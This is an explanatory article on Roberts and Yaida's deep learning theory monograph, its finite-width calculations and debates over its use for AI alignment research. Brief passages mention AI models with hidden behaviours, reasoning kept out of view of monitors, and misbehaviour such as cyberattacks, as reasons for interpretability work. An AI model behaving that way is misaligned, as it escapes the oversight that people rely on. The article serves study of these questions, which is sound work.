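# The Principles of Deep Learning Theory as a possible foundation for AI alignment

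## What the book sets out and how its calculation works

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (PDLT), by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida (2021), is a research monograph in the form of a textbook. It uses methods from theoretical physics to work out on paper how artificial neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions behind modern AI, behave with random settings and after training on data. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, see it as a possible foundation for interpreting and forecasting trained systems. Others object that it starts from the wrong idealization, or that it is too far from the largest current systems to help. Who is right depends a good deal on what the calculation covers and leaves out.

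The manuscript appeared in June 2021. Yaida was then at Facebook AI Research and Roberts at MIT and Salesforce, according to Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021). The book grew out of research with Boris Hanin of Princeton, whose name is also on the cover. Cambridge University Press published the 472-page print edition, Roberts and Yaida (2022), in May 2022.

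Roberts and Yaida argue that deep learning practice has far outpaced theory. They say theorists often make assumptions "so unrealistic that they lead to conclusions that are irrelevant" to networks as people use them, and that very little theory deals with depth at all. The program that runs a network already describes it at the microscopic level, but the field lacks a larger-scale account of why the trained network computes one function and not another. They compare this situation to the history of the steam engine, which engineers improved for decades before statistical mechanics derived the laws of heat from the motion of molecules. Physicists call such a larger-scale description an effective theory, which keeps only the quantities that matter at the chosen scale and accuracy.

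### The network and the quantity to calculate

The book is mainly about the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias to get its preactivation z. It then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to z. One common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Even a small network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 91 adjustable weights and biases.

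Training starts by drawing each weight at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance C_W/n, where n is the width of the preceding layer, and each bias from a Gaussian with variance C_b. If every weight started at zero instead, all neurons in a layer would perform the same computation, and a wide layer could do no more than a single neuron. Dividing by n keeps the sum over n incoming signals at a reasonable size. Gradient descent then computes the error on the training examples, finds how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

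Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with parameters θ, and θ⋆ for the parameters after training. Roberts and Yaida expand the trained function around the random start:

f(x; θ⋆) = f + (θ⋆ − θ) f′ + ½ (θ⋆ − θ)² f″ + …

where f and its derivatives on the right take their values at initialization. Three things make this expansion hard to use. It has infinitely many terms. Every term is random, because the start is random, and the terms depend on one another statistically. And θ⋆ depends on the initial draw, the data and the training algorithm all at once. The aim is nonetheless to compute the probability distribution of the trained function, given the data and the algorithm. For an arbitrary function with millions of parameters that would be hopeless; for wide layered networks it is not.

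### Infinite width

In the first layer, each preactivation is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers with the input supplying the weighting, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. From the second layer on, each preactivation adds up n products of a random weight and a random activation. As n grows, this sum too approaches a Gaussian, as sums of many small independent contributions generally do. In the limit, the neurons of a layer are statistically independent, and the covariance K between the preactivations for each pair of inputs describes the layer completely. One computes K layer by layer, from

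K (next layer) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ σ⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over a Gaussian with the present layer's K. Radford Neal introduced this limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, and later authors extended it to deep ones.

Training simplifies as well. Take the squared error as the measure of failure, with error ε on a training example x′. One small step of gradient descent then changes the output on any other input x by an amount proportional to −ε H(x, x′), where

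H(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ).

This H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function of two inputs that gives the effect of a training step on one upon the network's output on the other. If two photographs have a large H between them, correcting the network on one moves its answer on the other. At infinite width, H is the same for every random draw and stays the same throughout training. The equations of training are then linear, and their end point is

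f⋆(x) = f(x) − H(x, X) H(X, X)⁻¹ (f(X) − Y),

with X the training inputs and Y their correct outputs. Statisticians know this as kernel regression, that is, fitting a linear combination of features that somebody chose beforehand. Here the random initialization chose them. Each weight moves so little that the hidden layers respond to an input just as they did before training, although all the small movements together fit the data. Other researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime.

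Real multilayer networks change their internal representations in response to data (feature learning), and the function they learn depends on the training algorithm. Roberts and Yaida reject the infinite-width network as a model of deep learning because it has neither property. Their conclusion depends on how weights and learning rates scale with width, and it doesn't hold under two alternative scalings, the mean-field limit and maximal update parameterization (μP). The book keeps the scaling described above but makes the width finite.

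### The first correction

The book describes finite-width networks with an expansion in 1/n, where n is the width. The distribution of trained functions equals the infinite-width result, plus a correction divided by n, plus a correction divided by n², and so on, and the book stops after the 1/n term. At this accuracy, only f and its first three derivatives contribute, so the infinite series above reduces to four terms, and the distributions are nearly Gaussian.

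The deviation comes from random variation in the first layer. If the first layer's activations are held fixed, the second-layer preactivations are exactly Gaussian, with a variance set by the average squared activation in the first layer. But that average is itself random when the first layer has finitely many neurons. The preactivations of all second-layer neurons tend to be larger in magnitude when the average is high and smaller when it is low. The neurons are therefore not independent, and Roberts and Yaida describe them as interacting.

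A four-point correlation measures the effect. The two-point correlation G₂ is the average of z², the typical squared size of a preactivation. The four-point correlation G₄ is the average of zⱼ² zₖ² for two different neurons j and k in the same layer, and it would equal G₂² if the neurons were independent Gaussians. The excess G₄ − G₂² is zero at infinite width. At finite width, it measures how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, how strongly the neurons interact, and how much the typical signal size varies from one random network to the next.

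### A case with exact numbers

One network permits an exact calculation at any width and depth. In a deep linear network, σ does nothing at all, so each layer only multiplies by a random matrix. Such a network can compute nothing but linear functions, but its random statistics are already far from trivial. With biases at zero and all hidden layers of width n, the third chapter of Roberts and Yaida derives two rules for passing from one layer to the next:

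G₂ → C_W G₂

G₄ → C_W² (1 + 2/n) G₄

By the first rule, L layers multiply the squared signal by C_W^L. Over a hundred layers, this factor is about 14,000 when C_W = 1.1, so the outputs become extremely large, and about 0.00003 when C_W = 0.9, so almost all trace of the input disappears. Only C_W = 1 preserves the signal. Roberts and Yaida call this setting critical, by analogy with a magnet at the exact temperature between its ordered and disordered states.

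Criticality does not remove the factor (1 + 2/n) in the second rule. The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so L layers contribute L − 1 such factors, and the relative excess of the four-point correlation at the output is

(G₄ − G₂²)/G₂² = (1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1 ≈ 2(L − 1)/n.

A 1/n expansion keeps the approximation on the right. The last column below gives the limit of the excess, e^(2L/n) − 1, as width and depth go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

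| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Exact excess | First-order estimate | Limit at fixed L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.18 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 6.10 | 1.98 | 6.39 |

The excess depends almost entirely on the aspect ratio L/n, the network's depth divided by its width, so making a network ten times wider and ten times deeper barely changes it. The first-order estimate is off by less than a tenth at a ratio of 0.1, but the expansion fails at a ratio of 1, where the estimate is less than a third of the true value.

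The square network would also be a poor one to train. In a layer of a hundred neurons, the average squared preactivation varies from one random draw to another, with a standard deviation of about 47 percent of its mean in the tenth layer and two and a half times its mean in the hundredth. Signals explode in some draws and die out in others, even though the average over all draws is perfectly stable. Higher correlations are worse, with the corresponding six-point quantity at 1.7 times its Gaussian value at depth 10 and about 345 times at depth 100.

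### Other activation functions

With a nonlinear σ, the rules from layer to layer become averages over Gaussians and seldom have exact solutions, but one can work out their behaviour at large depth. Criticality now requires that neither a small change in an input's size nor a small difference between two inputs of equal size grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. Together, these two conditions fix C_b and C_W. For the ReLU they give C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, which practitioners already used under the name Kaiming initialization. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function through the origin, they give C_b = 0 and C_W = 1, and the squared signal then decays slowly, in proportion to one over the depth.

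Some activation functions have no critical setting. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that does not pass through the origin, would need its biases to have a negative variance, which is impossible. No choice of settings makes the softplus, a smoothed ReLU, critical, and Roberts and Yaida connect this with the common view among practitioners that the ReLU works better. These results are modest, but they concern choices people make when building networks.

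At criticality, the relative four-point excess grows linearly with L/n to leading order for both families of activation functions for which the book carries out the calculation. It grows as 5L/n for the ReLU and (2/3)L/n for tanh, compared with 2L/n for the linear network. A tanh network can therefore have an aspect ratio L/n about 7.5 times that of a ReLU network before the excess reaches the same size.

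Roberts and Yaida describe the procedure as a form of renormalization, a family of methods from physics for tracking which details of a system still matter at coarser scales. Physicists average over short-distance motion step by step and track how the strengths of the remaining interactions change. Roberts and Yaida average over the neurons of each layer in turn, and the remaining interaction grows relative to the signal. If it shrank instead, networks would resemble the infinite-width model more closely as they got deeper, and the correction would be of little interest.

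### Depth against width

Networks fall into three regimes according to their aspect ratio, L/n. When L/n is practically zero, the infinite-width description is adequate, and Roberts and Yaida call the network not really deep, however many layers it has. When L/n is small but not negligible, neurons interact, the network learns features, and the calculation to order 1/n is accurate. They call such networks effectively deep. When L/n is large, networks differ so much between random draws that there is no typical network to describe.

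Feature learning and harmful fluctuations both increase with L/n, so an intermediate ratio should be best. Roberts and Yaida estimate this ratio with tools from information theory. It depends on the activation function, as expected from the coefficients above, and they treat it as the upper limit of the range where their theory is effective. Residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, raise the best ratio. Part of the signal bypasses the random weights, so the network can have more layers before fluctuations dominate. Adding these connections to a network that is too deep for its width makes it easier to train and brings it back into the range where the calculation works.

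*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* claims that most networks in practical use have a small aspect ratio L/n (depth divided by width), and so fall in the favourable regime. This is plausible if only width and depth are considered, but a small L/n makes the correction small without showing that the remaining assumptions hold.

### Training at finite width

Everything since the four-point correlation has concerned networks before training. For training, the important change is that the NTK no longer stands still. When gradient descent moves the parameters, the derivatives in H move with them, at a rate given by

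Σᵢⱼ (∂²f(x)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x″)/∂θⱼ).

This is the differential of the NTK, or dNTK. To find how much H(x, x′) changes in one small step, up to a factor of the learning rate, we add the dNTK to the same term with x and x′ exchanged, multiply by the error on each training example x″, and sum over the examples. The similarity that the network assigns to two inputs therefore comes to depend on the data, which is how the book accounts for feature learning.

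A network with a single layer has no dNTK, because its output is linear in its parameters and the second derivatives are zero. The dNTK appears with a second layer and grows with depth. Its effect on the trained function is of order L/n, the same ratio that governs the four-point excess. Meta AI summarized the result by saying that the power of deep networks to learn representations is proportional to their depth-to-width ratio. This is true within the theory, but the theory treats L/n as small, so training always makes only a modest correction to random features. The theory would not describe a network whose training completely changed its representations.

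The end product is a formula for the fully trained network's output on a new input. It consists of the kernel-regression formula given earlier plus terms of order 1/n, which contain the dNTK and further objects that describe how the dNTK itself changes. A simplified model shows how to read it. Let wᵢ be the distance that parameter i has moved from its starting value, and keep terms up to the second order:

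f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x) + ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ψᵢⱼ(x).

Without the last term, this is ordinary linear regression on fixed features φᵢ. The last term makes the output's sensitivity to parameter i equal to φᵢ(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ ψᵢⱼ(x), which depends on the trained values wⱼ and therefore on the training data. These sums are the effective features. One can still regard the network as a regression model, but with features that training has adjusted, and proposals to use the theory in interpretability start from this reading.

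### Assumptions and checks

The formula and everything built on it assume an MLP whose weights start out random and independent, at or near the critical setting. Roberts and Yaida chose the MLP for teaching and expect the method to carry over to other layered designs once the equation linking neighbouring layers is replaced. They work through residual networks in an appendix and indicate how to proceed for transformers, the architecture of current language models. The exact distribution of the initial weights hardly matters, because for wide layers only its mean and variance affect the result to leading order. For tanh, the critical setting shifts slightly at finite width, from C_W = 1 to about 1 + 2/(3n).

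The loss and the optimizer matter more. The closed solution relies on the squared error, for which the error signal is the output minus the correct answer and the infinite-width equations are linear. The book discusses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, only in an aside in the infinite-width chapter. The finite-width calculation follows many small steps of plain gradient descent. The choice of algorithm does not affect the result at infinite width, but it does at order 1/n, so the answer for one optimizer may not hold for another. L/n must also be small, for the reason shown by the square network in the table.

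The book prints no comparisons between its formulas and measurements on real networks. Roberts and Yaida state that they checked every formula numerically and kept the results in "the privacy of our own computerized notebooks", arguing that a plot of two coinciding curves teaches little and that any reader can make one. This is reasonable for the statistics of random networks, because a reader can generate several thousand small MLPs on a laptop and measure the four-point excess directly. It is less satisfactory for trained networks, where a reader would want to know how large L/n can be, and on what data, before the first-order formula becomes noticeably inaccurate.

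## The case that the book could support safety research

The fullest case for PDLT as a tool for AI safety appeared in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, with an eight-page summary of the book's main results. Replying for both authors, Roberts endorsed the summary and agreed that connections between their effective theory and interpretability would be worth exploring. He did not address whether the safety arguments succeed.

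The post's author saw two advantages over earlier theory. First, finite networks can learn features, which the book's infinite-width networks cannot. Second, the finite-width formula contains a sum over many training steps. In the infinite-width limit, a single well-chosen step produces the fully trained network, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised as a reason to doubt that the limit applies to realistic models. On this basis, the author argued that the theory could help with forecasting, interpretability and the longer-term hope of reverse-engineering AI systems.

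### Forecasting what an architecture can do

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with quantities from biology. The forecasts assume that 2020 algorithms would suffice, given enough computation. In discussing that assumption, Cotra mentions the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function. The Alignment Forum post's author had objected to this use of the theorem in an April 2022 review of the report, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent reaches only some of the possible weights.

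According to PDLT, gradient descent brings a trained MLP close to the solution of a regression problem. One argument uses this result to conclude that MLPs cannot scale to general intelligence. Once training is over, regression is a very limited form of computation because it cannot use memory, and general intelligence presumably needs more than that. In the standard example, a network that has seen only sums below 100 will not learn to answer 99 + 1, although some setting of its weights would add correctly. The argument's author called the hypothesis it attacks "strawmannish", since hardly anyone expects plain MLPs to become generally intelligent.

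A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the argument leaves out the architectures that matter. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one word to the next and can do things with text that plain feedforward networks cannot, and the reader saw no reason the conclusion should apply to them or to transformers. The reviewer agreed. The review was meant to argue that the approximation theorem is not evidence for the scaling of deep learning, and to illustrate a strategy of deriving an effective theory for an architecture and then using it to argue that the architecture cannot acquire some capability.

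The same reader's second objection is more serious. The review described the functions that MLPs learn as roughly linear models with all possible features, but this rules out nothing, because any function is a linear model with itself as the only feature. The premise is informative only with an account of which features training can produce. PDLT has such an account when L/n is small, because the features then stay near their random starting values, but not for networks whose features have moved far from those values. The author briefly answered with the point about memory, but an MLP's lack of memory follows from having a fixed number of layers, each used once, and can be seen without a 1/n expansion. A language model also gets around this limit by reading each word it produces back in as input for the next.

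The language models of 2026 do research-level mathematics and long software projects, so the limitations of plain MLPs did not prevent deep learning as a whole from advancing.

The failure of this example doesn't refute the proposed strategy, and another exchange about the review shows why people would want it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum described the reviewer's dispute with Cotra as one over whether the brain relies on a special architecture that is outside the space of current algorithms and hard to find by search. By the commenter's rough reading, the reviewer gave this about 50 percent and Cotra about 10 percent, while the commenter thought even 5 percent generous. The commenter could attribute the gap only to different intuitions. A theory of which functions a given architecture learns would give people in such disputes something to argue about other than their priors, but it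 would have to cover transformers, which the example doesn't.

### Effective features or neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts and algorithms behind a trained network's behaviour, so they have to decide which parts to examine. Much early work examined single neurons by collecting the inputs that activated each one most strongly. Some neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

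A network's individual neurons need not correspond to meaningful properties of its data. The 2022 post offers PDLT as a way around this problem. The book rewrites the trained network as a regression on effective features, one for each parameter, and these may be more natural to study than neurons. As a test, the author suggested looking for the inputs that activate effective features most strongly, as others had done with neurons.

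The author also listed difficulties. One is that a network has as many effective features as weights. Two neighbouring layers of a thousand neurons have a million weights between them, so researchers would have far more effective features than neurons to study. The author suggested using very small models or finding a clever way to choose a subset, and wondered whether a few effective features might account for most of what the network computes. Another difficulty is that interpretability researchers describe circuits in which networks build complicated features from simpler ones in earlier layers, whereas the regression puts all effective features on the same level. The author wrote that circuits in vision models may be too fuzzy to show how the two descriptions fit together, and that a transformer that does modular arithmetic would be a better test because its circuit is crisp.

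Another difficulty is that, at leading order, the regression's predictions depend on the features only through the kernel H, a sum of products of features. Rotating the whole set, so that each new feature is a mixture of the old ones, leaves H and every prediction unchanged. The regression picture therefore gives no reason to prefer the feature attached to one weight over a mixture of thousands of features.

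Meanwhile, the premise about neurons has weakened. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for polysemanticity. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and architectures. In the image model behind much of the early work, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata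 calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single thing.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many expert subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

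Part of the earlier confusion came from asking only what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, also examines what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns single occasions, not everything a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword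 search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives evidence on the other side. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each piece of text to stop the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study does not test the 90 percent estimate, so both findings can be true. Even if they are, a person cannot read 286,000 clear neurons for every word.

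Researchers looked to PDLT's effective features because neurons seemed unreadable. The new findings remove much of that motive, since neurons are now fairly readable, as well as fewer in number and directly measurable. None of these studies examined effective features, so they do not show that such features are useless. But the findings fit poorly with the book's picture of training as a modest correction to a random start. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages or to steam engines and other technologies of the era. It is hard to see how a neuron would come to do that if its weights had barely moved from their random initial values.

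### The language and the program

The most ambitious hope for interpretability is to translate a trained AI system into code that people can read. The 2022 post divides this task in two. An architecture and a learning algorithm determine a "programming language", meaning the kinds of computation that training can produce. A particular training run then produces a "program" in that language. Most interpretability research examines particular trained models, so it tries to read programs. PDLT is a rare study of the language, because it derives results for a whole class of networks without specifying a dataset. If the division is sound, the two kinds of work complement each other and can proceed at the same time.

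The author explained the distinction with the example of a system that plans to turn people into paperclips. Finding the network's representation of paperclips is a separate task from finding how the network combines that concept with others into a plan. The language is the set of possible combinations.

The division is attractive, but it makes PDLT seem to offer more than it does. For an MLP with small L/n, the language amounts to regression with slightly adjusted features, and harmless and dangerous programs alike would be regressions of that kind. The theory is general because it leaves the dataset open, but what safety researchers most want to know about a system depends on its training data. A description of the language would help if it ruled out some dangerous computation altogether, or if it showed researchers where in the network to look. In the case for the book, the MLP argument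 is an example of the first, with the weaknesses described above, and effective features are a candidate for the second.

Full reverse engineering has also become less of a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the complete mechanisms of neural networks, now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that inspect internal activity are urgently needed. Another is the need to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. This doesn't refute the argument from languages and programs, but it does mean that a theory that helps safety through full reverse engineering will take longer to become useful. The team still does some basic research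 on how models think and generalize, and it describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction, which is closer to the purpose of an effective theory.

### Renormalization as a safety programme

Later safety researchers used the book's general approach, renormalization, more than its formula for trained networks. *Renormalization Redux*, a post on applying field theory to interpretability, calls the book the most accessible work in the area. The post keeps the book's layer-by-layer procedure and the depth-to-width ratio that controls it.

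The post also says that the theory of a nearly fixed NTK may be "just too weak" to get anyone far with the most advanced networks. Depth, width and some characteristic scale of the data all matter, but how they relate is unclear. The post cites encouraging experiments by David Berman and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which a renormalized description predicted better than the uncorrected NTK limit. But it says the result is unlikely to extend much further, because simple statistical methods already suffice for MNIST. The post contains no experiments of its own and calls its research questions "wildly speculative". One of them is whether renormalization could strip noise from the interactions between features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary.

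One commenter illustrated the main worry with a tiger described only by chemical measurements at millions of points, in scrambled order. Physics might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but the commenter questioned whether it would ever find the difference between liver and muscle. Methods that average over neurons seem to assume that the neurons are much alike, and the neuron studies of 2026 strengthen this worry because they found neurons with many distinct, nameable functions. One of the post's authors answered that physicists already handle such mixtures. In an impure metal, they treat the few nearest impurities individually and average over the distant ones. Likewise, a researcher could describe the handful of circuits behind a behaviour one by one and use field theory for the rest. Researchers can already try a modest version of this when an interpretation fails to reproduce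 a network exactly, by modelling the leftover error as nearly Gaussian instead of only measuring its size. Neither author believed that AI systems as a whole are in the nearly Gaussian regime.

Lauren Greenspan then wrote a roadmap, published in March 2025, for PIBBSS, a research organization now called Principles of Intelligence. It presents renormalization as an "opportunity space" for AI safety and distinguishes two uses of the word. In implicit renormalization, a network organizes data into coarser and finer patterns, a process that theories such as PDLT partly describe. In explicit renormalization, a researcher uses a tool to turn the trained network into something a person can understand.

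The roadmap acknowledges that neural networks lack some of the structure found in physical systems. Distance determines which parts of a physical system can affect each other directly, but networks have no agreed equivalent. The scales of physics are often many orders of magnitude apart, which is why a bridge engineer can ignore quantum mechanics, and networks have no such gaps. It is also unclear whether a concept like deception corresponds to anything these methods could detect. The roadmap was written in preparation for a call for collaborators and reports no results.

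Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, turned the roadmap into a technical agenda. From PDLT they take a compact reading of the finite-width formula: it is approximately kernel regression, with the initial NTK replaced by the average of the initial NTK and the NTK measured after training. The simplified model from the previous section shows where the average comes from. With φᵢ the initial features and φᵢ⋆ the effective features after training, its change in output is

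f(x) − f₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ½[φᵢ(x) + φᵢ⋆(x)].

Averaging the two kernels gives the same result as averaging the features, as long as the features have changed only a little. This is convenient for interpretability because anyone with a network's initial and trained weights can compute both kernels.

The kernel's eigenvectors are independent patterns over the data, and their eigenvalues λ also give them an order that the individual effective features lack. With a fixed kernel and learning rate η, one training step multiplies the error along each pattern by 1 − ηλ. After fifty steps, half a percent of the error remains if ηλ is 0.1, but 95 percent remains if ηλ is 0.001, so the network has hardly learned the second pattern. Greenspan and colleagues propose to discard the patterns whose eigenvalues fall below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff gives successively coarser approximations to the same network.

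Greenspan and colleagues find two things missing. The regime where the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays nearly fixed has almost no feature learning, so the theory covers little of what makes trained models interesting. And current interpretability tools don't limit how much the details they leave out can matter. Sparse autoencoders can find different features in different training runs, and these features are not guaranteed to match the network's own computation. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, for a chosen behaviour X, a coarse description of the network and a tolerance ε, no disturbance confined to the discarded details can change X by more than ε. Such a bound would rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in those details.

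PDLT does not supply a bound of this kind, because its results are averages over random initial weights and a worst-case guarantee has to hold for the specific network being deployed. Small eigenvalues are no guarantee either, since a pattern that appears in very few training examples may have a small eigenvalue and still determine what the network does when that rare input arrives. Greenspan and colleagues say their approach could fail in a related way, through what physicists call a "dangerously irrelevant" quantity, which shrinks as the description gets coarser but still affects large-scale behaviour.

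Their method follows the path of sparse autoencoders, which began with a toy model of how networks pack many features into few neurons and became a standard tool in under a year. They would first build a toy model of renormalization, probably by training small networks on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, and then a general tool for extracting features at several scales from real networks. They leave both for future work. The closest work to a first step is a 2025 paper by their co-author Jennifer Lin, which they cite as a hypothesis for identifying features with the NTK of a trained network. They expect bounds to be easiest to prove in toy models, and warn that guarantees may weaken on real systems and that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest ones.

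## Does the book start from the right infinite-width limit?

The main technical objection to PDLT is that it starts from an infinitely wide network that learns no features and treats feature learning as a small correction. Infinitely wide networks can learn features if their outputs and learning rates scale differently with width. If real networks are closer to that limit, the book starts from the wrong approximation, and adding more correction terms may never make it accurate.

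### One network, two scalings

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = c Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and all of them start at random values of size about 1. With c = 1/√n, the random terms add up to an output of ordinary size. This is the book's scaling, except that the book puts the factor into the variance of the weights. With c = 1/n, the output is an average over neurons and starts close to zero.

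Suppose every weight wᵢ moves by a distance δ in whichever direction raises the output. Each neuron then adds about cδ to the output, and all n together add about ncδ, so changing the output by 1 requires δ to be about 1/(nc). Under the book's scaling, δ is about 1/√n, so each neuron responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training. Under the other scaling, δ is about 1, which is large enough for training to substantially change how the neurons respond.

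The NTK of this network is an average with one term per neuron, as Halverson (2025) shows for the 1/√n case in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*. It can therefore change only if the neurons do. Under the book's scaling it changes by only about 1/n, even less than the weights, because each neuron's shift has the sign of its own aᵢ and these random signs mostly cancel in the average. The two cases compare as follows for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants.

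| | c = 1/√n | c = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate needed | 1 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each neuron's weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative change in the NTK | 0.0001 | 1 |

The difference also shows up in small networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three on two-dimensional inputs. The larger network's output is multiplied by α/n. With α = 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the directions of the three neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls.

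### From two layers to μP

Several groups worked out the 1/n case for a single hidden layer around 2018. Because the output is an average over neurons, one can track the distribution of their weights instead of each neuron, and training moves that distribution along a predictable path. Physicists call this kind of replacement a mean field, so the limit is called the mean-field limit. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to networks of any depth as the maximal update parameterization, or μP. They also found that, at fixed depth, the features either freeze or evolve as width grows under every scaling that neither blows up nor prevents learning.

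μP has a practical use. Under the standard scaling the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Under μP it stays nearly constant, and they can tune a narrow, cheap model and carry the settings over to a wide one. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who had been sceptical of deep learning theory, wrote in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that many consider this the field's clearest application. It is also evidence that the feature-learning limit describes something about real training runs, though the theory behind it is less complete than its success suggests. The theorems concern infinite width, while transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stabilize at the widths people use. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which a few summary statistics settle down early under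 μP and roughly determine the best settings.

### Modular addition

Dmitry Vaintrob of Principles of Intelligence made this objection most forcefully, in a comment on an earlier post by Chan, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). Vaintrob argued that the NTK with higher-order corrections keeps most of the NTK's poor generalization because the expansion always starts from a trivial theory, and that non-trivial starting points exist and behave better. The example was modular addition, where a network sees some sums, such as 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5, and has to fill in the rest of the addition table. According to Vaintrob, mean-field theory reproduces the algorithm that trained networks find, and the NTK does not.

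The NTK fails for an MLP that receives the two numbers as arbitrary labels, with no information about their order, and scores each possible answer separately. Before training, the infinite-width kernel between two sums depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. Suppose that 2 + 4 is the only sum modulo 5 missing from the training data. Its nearest neighbours are the four other sums that begin with 2 and the four others that end with 4. Their answers are 2, 3, 4 and 0, each twice. The correct answer, 1, is not among them, because every answer occurs exactly once in each row and column of the addition table. Kernel regression gives higher scores to the answers of the nearest examples, so it does worse than guessing.

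Trained networks solve modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles, using sines and cosines called Fourier features. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed the NTK of a one-layer MLP that had learned modular addition, and recovered families of Fourier features from the kernel's leading eigenvectors. So the kernel can contain the algorithm after training. This supports using the NTK to measure what a network has learned, as some interpretability proposals do. It doesn't support the book's expansion, which assumes that the kernel changes only slightly, because the initial kernel contains nothing about arithmetic and training has to supply all of it. The expansion might correctly describe the Fourier features when they first appear, but there is no reason to expect it to be accurate once they dominate the kernel.

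Vaintrob gave no proof of the general claim about higher-order corrections. The nearest formal result is joint work with Kaarel Hänni, which Vaintrob presented at the Fields Institute in April (*ML, Mean Field Theory and complexity*, 2026). The result is that, at fixed depth, a model generalizes well at any width if and only if it generalizes well at infinite width in the mean-field regime. That would make the mean-field limit the right one to start from. But the theorem is about Bayesian learning, which amounts to drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the data, and gradient descent may find different networks. The theorem also doesn't address how well a corrected NTK would do. Modular addition is a convincing counterexample to the uncorrected theory, and a strong reason to doubt the corrected one on tasks where the random features are useless.

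The critics' readers seem to be moving toward the same view. One self-described fan of PDLT, replying to Chan, guessed that mean-field theory was the more relevant description but admitted not having studied it. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction from Vaintrob's organization, calls the mean-field approach badly neglected in interpretability.

### Whether finite size helps

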